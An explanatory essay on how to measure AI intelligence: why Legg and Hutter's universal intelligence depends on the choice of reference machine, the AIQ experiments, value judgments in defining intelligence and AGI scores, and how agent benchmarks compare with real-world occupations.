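AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure based on an ordinary machine. The worst possible policy, which seeks out low rewards, is not computable, but a computer can store its actions for a long opening stretch in a table, and discounting means that later actions barely affect the score. If that table becomes the dogma, AIXI follows it and scores barely above the worst possible agent.

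Someone can also make AIXI score badly by changing the measure and keeping AIXI the same. AIXI's reference machine determines its first action. The new measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever they do later.

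Finally, any policy that a computer can run can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. On a machine whose dogma matches the policy, AIXI has the top score and behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy's score must be almost as high. "Do nothing" can therefore rank among the most intelligent policies. The maximum itself may be low on such a machine, so a high rank doesn't mean the policy earns much reward.

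Legg and Veness (2011) had offered a partial defence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to do well on any machine after training on sample environments, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. Practice would probably help an AIXI whose opening move leads to hell, since it would see its rewards vanish and try something else. Practice would less clearly help a dogmatic AIXI, which tries something else only when obedience earns almost no reward. And an agent that has practised on the environments the machine weights most heavily has already adapted to a task mix that somebody chose.

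#### Why nothing dominates

Pareto optimality might offer a way to judge agents without assigning weights to environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every reference machine, which seemed to show that it was a good agent.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than the policy somewhere, the two must act differently at some point. One can therefore build an environment that leads both to the earliest suitable point, then gives full reward forever for the policy's action and nothing for any other. The policy beats the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment",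 and every policy has one for each potential rival.

If a test has three tasks and one system scores higher on all three, no choice of weights can reverse the order. No system can have that advantage when the test includes all computable environments. If two deterministic agents, A and B, would act differently in a situation both could reach, each has a "buddy environment" in which it outscores the other. A reference machine can give nearly all the weight to either environment, so some machine ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.

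Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's problems to a lack of exploration. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so its early biases fade, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its biases can persist. A variant called BayesExp explores more, and over time its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, on any machine. That gives a standard that doesn't depend on the machine, but it's odd because it compares the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. An agent can therefore meet the standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters. BayesExp must also take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

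### The search for a neutral machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's size, for instance by its number of states and symbols, which might be a principled way to exclude obviously rigged machines. This would exclude a machine with a million random bits built into it, but not one that gives the most weight to a very simple environment. Someone would still have to choose among the small machines that remain. Counting states and symbols is also specific to Turing machines, and a different formal model of computation could rank other machines as the smallest.

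#### Short compilers

Another idea is to compare machines by how many extra bits each needs to run the other's programs. Müller's rigged machine needs one extra bit to run the sensible machine's programs, but the sensible machine needs about a million to run the rigged machine's. Leike and Hutter therefore consider requiring short compilers in both directions, and work out upper limits on compiler length for their own bad machines. In the table, $U$ is the ordinary machine, $K(\cdot)$ is the length of the shortest description on it, $m$ is the agent's lifetime in steps and $\pi$ is the policy that serves as the dogma.

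| Bad machine | Extra bits for $U$ to run it | Extra bits for it to run $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| All policies tie | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the limit for the machine on which all policies tie is a million bits, so a strict rule might well exclude it. But a rule that requires short compilers would admit the dogmatic machine, which is one of the worst in the paper. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs after only 7 extra bits. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of $\varepsilon$ and of the dogma, and the dogma "do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be. The rule would also admit Hibbard's machine when the favoured environment is simple, since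 that machine needs only eight zeros to behave normally.

Leike and Hutter raise the more basic objection that the rule already requires a good reference machine to find one, because whether a compiler is short depends on which other machine is involved.

#### Müller's random walk

Müller tried to avoid that circularity by comparing all the machines with each other at once. In his scheme, a universal machine receives random bits one at a time. After each bit, it behaves like another machine, namely the original with that bit already read, so the process is a random walk from machine to machine. A contrived machine should be hard to reach, because reaching it would take a long and specific string of bits. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, they would measure how natural each machine is, and one could use them as weights to average complexity over all machines.

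Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines. The first reads one bit, the next reads two, the next three, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, the walk escapes to an ordinary machine, and otherwise it moves one place along the chain. The chance of escape is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the next and 1/8 after that. The chance of never escaping is

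$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \cdots \approx 0.289$$

So the walk can leave and never return, which rules out stable frequencies. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but the probabilities then depend on which set is chosen. Müller shows that if one set works, so does the set obtained by systematically renaming all the outputs, and the probabilities move to the new names. He gives the example of measuring the complexity of the state of a box of gas. Someone first has to write the state as a string of bits, and could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. These conventions give different complexities, and neither is more correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on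 the machine will run into this ambiguity and must fail. He argues for this conclusion but does not prove it. The argument applies directly to universal intelligence, where an environment's complexity is the complexity of its number in a list, and someone has to choose how to write that list.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and that people can more easily argue for a natural encoding than for a natural Turing machine. That may help them agree, though the treatise says it by no means solves the problem.

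#### Symmetry

Alexander and Hutter looked for a property that a good reference machine should have, rather than a single best machine. They allowed negative rewards, or punishments, and paired each environment with a mirror image in which every reward becomes an equal punishment and vice versa. A machine is symmetric if both members of each pair have the same complexity.

Any machine can be made symmetric with a suitable encoding. Each program gets an extra first bit, which determines whether the machine runs the rest as written or with the rewards reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. For example, if it always presses the same button and earns 0.3 in some environment, it loses 0.3 in the mirror image, which has the same weight. An agent that copies another but treats punishments as rewards scores the exact negative of the other agent's score. Alexander and colleagues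 later proved that any weighted measure has either both of these properties or neither, which they take as some justification for wanting symmetry. They still describe intrinsically desirable properties of machines as elusive.

Symmetry gives the scale a sensible zero and removes the reward for blind luck. It does little about favouritism, because any reference machine can be made symmetric. If we make the chess machine symmetric, chess and reversed chess each get a weight of 1/4, and everything else still shares at most 1/256.

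#### Machines that resemble the world

Other proposals base the reference machine on physics instead of seeking a neutral one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This would replace a choice of language with a fact about nature, but someone would still have to justify giving more weight to environments that fit in a small volume. The paper also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who pioneered weighting hypotheses by program length, found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the theory.

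Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic for the reference machine. Numbers can be similar in many more ways than bare symbols can (7.1 is close to 7.2, for example), so an agent has more ways to recognise a familiar situation. Physics describes the world largely with numerical variables, and the best human predictions come from numerical programs. Hibbard acknowledges that the definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions that people develop by using their minds in the physical world.

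Legg and Veness describe how using other languages would change which environments count for more. A machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog, which is built around logical rules, to environments with a logical structure. A very simple machine would emphasise small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests, and a more complicated one could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. All of these machines are sensible choices, but they emphasise different abilities.

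### Letting environments vote

Alexander's 2019 paper removes the weights. He treats environments as voters in an election between "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". Each environment votes according to which agent earns more reward there. The margin doesn't matter, so winning by 10,000 counts the same as winning by 0.00001.

Arrow's impossibility theorem limits this when there are finitely many voters. Suppose a voting rule must respect unanimous preferences and decide between any two options only by how voters rank those two. With three or more options, the only such rule is to make one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are other rules, which use a mathematical object called an ultrafilter.

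An ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs, which are sets of environments whose agreement decides the election. The empty set is not a winning bloc, and a winning bloc still wins if more environments are added to it. The environments shared by any two winning blocs also form a winning bloc. For every set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does. One way to satisfy these rules is to pick a single environment and say that a bloc wins if it contains that environment, which makes it a dictator. An ultrafilter without a dictator is called free. Under a free ultrafilter no finite set of environments can win, so a few very simple environments can't settle the result as they can in Legg and Hutter's measure.

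The comparison is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can use the method to compare two actual agents. Alexander accepts this and suggests, perhaps half seriously, that it vindicates scholars who hold that intelligence can't be defined.

Choosing an ultrafilter raises the same problem as choosing weights. If agent A wins in every even-numbered environment and agent B in every odd-numbered one, the ultrafilter alone determines which set of environments is the winning bloc, and so which agent ranks higher. Alexander says that different electorates can rank the same agents differently, and thinks this is right because they may be measuring different types of intelligence.

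The method has another drawback for anyone interested in general ability. Suppose A does better when an environment's first observation is an even number, and B does better when it is odd. A third agent could check the first observation and then act as whichever of the two is better, so it would never do worse than either. Alexander proves that such an agent is always rated exactly equal to A or to B. Legg and Hutter's measure would rate it above both, which seems closer to what people mean by general intelligence.

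### What happens on an ordinary machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived. The proofs show that, for any two agents, some machine reverses their order, but they don't show that even two natural machines rank agents differently. Ordinary programming languages might rank most agents alike, and Legg and Hutter report that the order of the simple agents they considered was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Experiments are needed to find out how much the choice matters in practice.

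Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), with a reference machine based on a tiny programming language called BF. BF has eight symbols, which move along a tape, add or subtract one, read, write, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness generated the test's environments by writing BF programs at random. This process already favours short programs, so the test can take an unweighted average of the rewards.

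The researchers adapted the language so that the agent's present and past actions go on the input tape. The program's first output symbol, rescaled to between −100 and 100, is the reward, and the next is the observation. An added instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 steps of computation in a turn, which left about 90%. A further bit reverses the rewards in half the cases, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

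The test covered six kinds of agent, in roughly increasing order of sophistication:

- Random picks any action.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, which learns how good each action is after each observation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by building a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

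Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation. In trials of 100,000 turns, Random scored zero as expected and the others ranked in the order listed, with MC-AIXI highest. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score.

In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. Their order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI dropped from first place, apparently because its complicated model takes a long time to learn. Early attempts to modify it to also do well in short trials failed. Trial length therefore affected which agent came first, even though the reference machine stayed the same.

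The researchers then varied the machine. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, used more cells for the observation, swapped the order of reward and observation, discounted later rewards, and allowed more computation per turn. None of these changes affected the results qualitatively, although larger ranges of actions and observations slowed learning.

This is encouraging evidence against the idea that rankings flip at the slightest change. But all the variants were dialects of one language, and Legg and Veness say they have only "one data point", though they take some hope from the fact that BF was the first and only machine they tried. They had also tuned most of the agents' settings to get the best scores on this test. And the agents were easy to rank, since most of them add something to a simpler one. An agent that can do nearly everything another can, and more,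 will score higher under most reasonable weights.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the AIQ experiment and also varied the numbers of possible actions and observations. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents agreed well with the original, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of its kind at the time, despite several known limitations. A replication on the same reference machine can show that the scores are reproducible, but not that another machine would rank the agents in the same order.

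Legg and Veness mention a more surprising effect of the choice of environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and programs in small worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than a simple Q-learning program, which keeps a table of average rewards. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. The test wasn't designed to make people score badly, and few would conclude from it that the program is as intelligent as a person.

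Legg and Veness call for tests on more reference machines and suggest one with three registers instead of a tape. Testing different agents would also help. For example, testing a specialist in lists and a specialist in logical rules on both a Lisp-like and a Prolog-like machine would reveal much more about the machine's effect than another ranking from Random to MC-AIXI.

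## Is deciding what counts as intelligence a value judgment?

Anyone who prefers a Lisp-like reference machine to a Prolog-like one needs some idea of which abilities intelligence includes. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that nobody can form that idea, for IQ tests or AI benchmarks, without judging what is worth doing. They use "ethical values" broadly, for any view about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing, so a company that wants better coding tools has such values too. They are largely right about the choice of abilities, but people can measure those abilities neutrally once they have chosen them.

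### A word that describes and praises

Philosophers call a concept thick if it combines description with evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with "bad", a word that expresses an evaluation but hardly any description. Calling an act selfish also evaluates it, but the word fits only if whoever did it put themselves ahead of others to some degree.

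Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that intelligence, in the sense in which people can have more or less of it, is a thick concept, meaning that calling someone intelligent both describes their abilities and praises them. Suppose two psychologists disagree about whether skill at reading other people's moods belongs in an intelligence test. They might accept all the research on how that skill works and how it relates to other skills, and still disagree. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that values play a central role in deciding what counts as intelligence, and that this is why experts disagree about it even within a single culture.

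Disagreement about what counts as intelligence doesn't by itself prove that the decision is a value judgment. People also disagree about where hills end and mountains begin, though calling something a mountain doesn't praise it. Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation in a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, is part of the word's meaning or only of how people normally use it. The encyclopedia's example is "lewd". Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word can still put it in scare quotes and mean only "overtly sexual". A psychologist could likewise use "intelligent" to mean "good at these fifteen tasks" without intending praise.

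Even if the psychologist is right, no test can include every possible task, so someone has to decide which are significant enough to test. Calling the result "intelligence" or "general capability" then encourages readers to assume that the chosen tasks are the ones that matter.

### The precedent of IQ tests

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify students with learning difficulties. That purpose gave them a reason to test abilities needed for schoolwork and leave out others, such as a talent for settling quarrels.

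Later users had other purposes. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. In the United States, the psychologist Henry Goddard described "feebleminded" people as "a more primitive form of humanity". The tasks in the tests could not support a judgment of a person's worth, but an article in The Psychologist argues that Goddard and his contemporaries treated the scores as one.

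Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take much of their analysis from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, Anderson (2002) defends the feminist view that science neither is nor should be neutral among social and political values. She describes how an IQ score can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If teachers wrongly expect less of black students, some of them may give up. If the school then gives fewer resources to students with low scores, their later results get worse, and IQ seems to explain a gap that the school helped create.

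Most of this is a claim about causes, which researchers can test, for example by changing how schools allocate resources. They make a value judgment when they choose what to study. Anderson would have them study what members of every group need to develop their potential, and what prevents them from doing so.

### The same choices in AI benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li begin their discussion of AI benchmarks with the choice of tasks and weights, which they say depends on the abilities people want to encourage in AI systems. Some critics complain that benchmark makers use whatever data is convenient. A test-maker who does that may not have judged anything to be important, but anyone who relies on the score as a measure of general ability is treating those tasks as the important ones.

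Values also affect how people judge a test's construct validity, or how well it measures what it claims to measure. A test's results might match those of other accepted tests but predict little outside the laboratory, or the reverse, and someone has to decide which failure is worse. AI researchers often check a system only on held-out examples from the dataset they trained it on. A speech recogniser can pass that check on American recordings and still fail with speakers in Glasgow. How much evidence to demand also depends on how much harm an error would do, which is greater for a medical device than for a toy.

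Their last concern is path dependence, in which early choices make the alternatives harder to pursue. A popular benchmark attracts money, software and researchers to the kinds of model that do well on it, so other kinds fall further behind. For example, object-recognition models rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and the usual vision benchmarks don't penalise this. Nobody knows what models researchers would have built if the benchmarks had rewarded attention to shape.

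Whether to compare models as they are or as they would be with equal investment is a value judgment. Someone buying a model today needs to know how models perform now, while someone funding research may care more about how they would have performed with equal investment, which is a factual question but a hard one.

### Giving the word a technical meaning

A scientist might try to avoid value judgments by replacing an everyday word with a technical term. In *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview with 3:16, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes well-being researchers who try this. *Universal Intelligence* also replaces an everyday notion with a precise one. Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, extracted the features they considered essential, and expressed them mathematically.

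A formal definition such as Legg and Hutter's at least lets people who disagree about the everyday word "intelligence" discuss the same quantity. But someone has to decide which features are essential, and Legg and Hutter's formula still needs a reference machine, the choice of which can change the rankings. Some psychologists would instead define intelligence as the general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that researchers also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and that the general factor does not settle what those abilities include.

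In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They first define generality as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution $Q$. This avoids any claim about a hidden quality called intelligence, but $Q$ is still a task mix that somebody has to choose. In their example, an engineer builds a general robot for handball, badminton and polo. A robot that can also cook gets no credit for it, because cooking isn't in $Q$. They say that an evaluator needs only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but the evaluator must still decide what the sample should represent.

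They add that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and call a model more general if its successes are less spread out along that scale. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a spread of about 9.1, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 20 has a spread of about 25.8. The weaker model therefore counts as almost three times as general. That may be a sensible measure of consistency, but anyone ranking models overall still has to decide how much consistency matters compared with solving harder tasks.

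### Judging a test by what it predicts

The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought an IQ test was valid if it helped predict how well people would perform "in a larger, more important sphere of activity". Like weighting tasks to fit a known use, this standard works only once people agree on what the test should predict. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict health, education and success at work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that these predictions impress people because people value those outcomes. If one test predicted health better and another predicted earnings better, more data wouldn't show which was the better test of intelligence.

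AI benchmarks can diverge in the same way. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't necessarily get better ratings. This is a reason not to use the puzzles to forecast what users will like, but they may still predict something else, such as how well a model copes with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

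### Stating the weights

The most convincing defence of neutrality is that a score is a fact relative to its weights. In the earlier three-task example, system A scores 72 and system B scores 63 when coding has 60% of the weight. Anyone can check these scores, even if they strongly disagree with the weights.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can accept this. They say values should inform the choice of tasks and standards, but researchers should then judge the results only by considerations that help them reach the truth. For example, a test-maker who cares about hospitals may give care coordination tasks more weight but may not mark the answers more generously.

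A problem arises when someone restates "A scores higher with these weights" as "A is more capable". In *Value-Added Science*, an essay for the London School of Economics, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim a "mixed claim" if the definition of one of its variables depends on a value judgment. "A is more capable" is a mixed claim if the weights behind it reflect what somebody considers important. Whether it is true can depend on how "capable" is defined, so anyone who buys A because of it needs a reason to accept that definition.

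Stating the weights may not be enough either. In a position paper, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a score is evidence of ability only if we assume something about how ability produces answers. For example, a pupil needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1, but for other questions any one of several skills may be enough. An evaluator who mistakes one kind of question for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about which skills a model has. Jo and Wilson add that no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, because each has different assumptions and trade-offs. Many of those assumptions can be tested, so choosing between them is often a scientific problem rather than a disagreement about values.

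### Definitions that leave room for values

Some researchers put the choice into the definition itself. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives his formula for "pragmatic general intelligence":

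$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

$V$ is the expected reward for policy $\pi$ when it pursues goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over a period $T$. The weight $\nu$ depends on the environment, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the goal in that environment. $\tau$ is 1 if the length of the period makes sense for the goal and 0 otherwise.

In Legg and Hutter's measure, each environment includes its own goal, so protecting a simulated town and harming it get similar weights. Goertzel separates goals from environments, which allows goals to be weighted separately. Suppose agent A scores 0.8 at protecting the town and 0.3 at harming it, while agent B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two goals have equal weight, B wins 0.75 to 0.55. If protection has 90% of the weight, A wins 0.75 to 0.63.

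Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version that divides achievement by the computing resources an agent uses. If A needs twice as much computation as B, A's score falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and B again scores higher. Anyone using the formula must decide which goals count and whether economy is part of intelligence.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* builds its task values into a formula for how efficiently a system learns. With some subscripts left out, the formula is

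$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

The average covers all tasks $T$ in a chosen scope, and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which a task counts as solved. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, $GD$ measures how far the task requires the system to go beyond what it started with and what it learned in training. $P$ is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and $E$ is how much relevant new information it received in training.

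If $GD$ is 0.6 and $P$ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1 for a system that needs 0.5 units of experience. For a system that needs only 0.2 units, it is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, so that system counts as twice as intelligent on the task.

In Chollet's definition of intelligence, $\omega_T$ is the task value, which he derives from a "task and skill value function". He says this function sets the definition's "subjective frame of reference". It also puts skill at different tasks on a common scale, so the results can be averaged. He takes human intelligence as the reference point because he thinks any measure of intelligence is tied to a range of uses. For a test of human-like intelligence, he recommends tasks that assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as basic ideas about objects and small numbers.

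Chollet also chose to measure how efficiently a system learns, and no value of $\omega_T$ changes that. A system that could already do every task without learning would score poorly, although a hospital might prefer it to a fast learner. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that it is. He says that other definitions may be valid, and that he wanted one that would be useful for research.

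### Ten domains at ten percent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They divide thinking into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
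- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human abilities tend to vary together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the theory fixed the domains in advance, a developer can't pass by picking the ones in which its system excels. But the paper distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight the results.

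Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% of the total "to prioritize breadth", and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also weight the skills within domains. Planning gets 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer, and induction, or working out the rule behind some examples, gets 4%.

By this measure GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have it. Someone who considers the weakness especially serious might count memory storage twice. The overall score would then average eleven equal shares instead of ten, and GPT-5 would score 570/11, or about 52%.

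| Domain that counts double | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Long-term memory storage | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| Speed | 27.3% | 54.5% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 24.5% | 58.2% |
| Mathematics | 28.2% | 60.9% |

Doubling a domain's weight raises a model's total only if the model does better in that domain than overall. "Double" can mean two things. Under one meaning, memory storage gets 20% of the total, the other nine domains share the remaining 80%, and GPT-5 scores 50.7%.

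These changes are modest, and no set of weights for the ten domains could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every one. The way of combining the domains can matter much more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which multiply the results so that one very weak domain sharply lowers the total. A single zero would make the whole score zero, so the paper uses a stabilising value of one millionth. Replacing the zero among GPT-5's ten domain scores with that value gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while using one thousandth gives about 31%. Penalising weaknesses harshly may be sensible, but here the result depends heavily on the stabilising value, which has no obvious meaning.

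A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% however the domains are weighted, so whether it deserves to be called AGI depends on which abilities are on the list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten domains come from a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They explain that they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts.

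*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability, because of evidence that the body is central to human thinking. Four cognitive domains make up the other half. A chatbot with full marks in all four and zero for sensory and motor ability would score 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would not penalize its lack of motor skills.

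## Whose work and goals do practical benchmarks represent?

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from psychology, but most practical benchmarks take their tasks from jobs, exams or existing data. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no such set of tasks can represent everything a general system might do. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. The museum has rooms for categories such as carrots and tall things, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

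Raji and colleagues' main examples were two of the leading benchmarks of the time, ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding English. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Raji and colleagues call such lists "samples of convenience". They recommend that benchmarks test specific, clearly defined tasks, and don't think adding more tasks to the lists would help.

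A finite set of tasks can still be representative. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a whole country because the pollster has a defined population and can draw people from all of it. GLUE had no defined population of tasks to draw from, since nobody had listed all the things people do with language and how much each matters. Something like that list does exist for paid work. Governments classify occupations and count the people in them, so researchers can check how closely benchmarks match the work people do.

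### Comparing benchmarks with the labour market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for AI agents, here meaning systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. They compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job.

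Wang and colleagues classified benchmark tasks using O\*NET's 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and its 41 general activities that recur across many jobs, such as "getting information". They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and both lists, and asked it to pick every category that applied. To save money, they cut the set to 10,288 tasks by sampling the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added almost no new categories.

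GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%. The main text describes a check of 90 tasks in which human annotators agreed with 90.9% of the job family labels and 89.3% of the activity labels. An appendix describes a larger check of 20 tasks per benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Some of the disagreements have no clear answer. For example, a request to build a system that recommends music could belong to media or to computing.

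Computing and mathematics dominated the tasks, although by Wang and colleagues' count this family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other families received very little attention even though people do most of their work on computers:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
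| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The smallest shares are the least certain. The legal share, 0.3%, is about 58 of 19,179 examples, a total that presumably counts some tasks more than once because they belong to several families. If a tenth of all the labels were wrong and 3% of those should have been legal, the legal share would double, but only to 0.6%.

The benchmarks also focused mostly on two work activities, "getting information" and "working with computers." These accounted for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weighted it by how important each activity is to each job. The benchmarks mostly ignored interaction with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

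This audit has its own task mix, which counts a five-minute exercise as much as a week-long project. Its sampling rule kept about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, whether they started with 400 or 16,000. It also compares benchmarks with US employment and pay, but a benchmark that matched US employment perfectly would still leave out unpaid work and most of the world's workers. Wang and colleagues have therefore shown that benchmarks differ from one reasonable standard, without showing that it is the right one.

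### Why programming gets so much attention

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Benchmark makers favour tasks they can describe in a few sentences and check easily. A computer can test a programmer's bug fix in seconds, but it might take a year to find out whether a manager reorganised a department well.

They infer this motive from the pattern of tasks, and a broader review gives it some support. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 12.3% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them from such data. Raji and colleagues' complaint about samples of convenience therefore applies to about two benchmarks in five. More than half of the makers had at least partly defined a range of tasks and deliberately chosen examples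 from it.

There is also a good reason to test programming heavily. People use software in almost every field, so an agent that writes it well might speed up many other kinds of work. Wang and colleagues accept this but add that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields.

How far programming skill carries over to other work is a factual question, and *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It tested agents on professional tasks from 35 occupations. Models that did better in computing and mathematics usually did better in management too, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.3-Codex, a version of OpenAI's model specialised for programming, scored higher than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 in computing (35.1% to 31.6%) but lower in management (20.1% to 26.7%). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were almost level in computing (39.2% and 39.4%), but Claude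 scored higher in management (38.8% to 30.5%).

The main set has only 65 tasks across all the occupations, so luck on a few of them could explain these gaps. Still, in both pairs, a buyer who wanted help with management but looked only at the computing scores would have picked the model that scored lower on management. Programming skill seems to carry over partly to other work, but not reliably enough to replace tests of that work.

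### Three rules for choosing tasks

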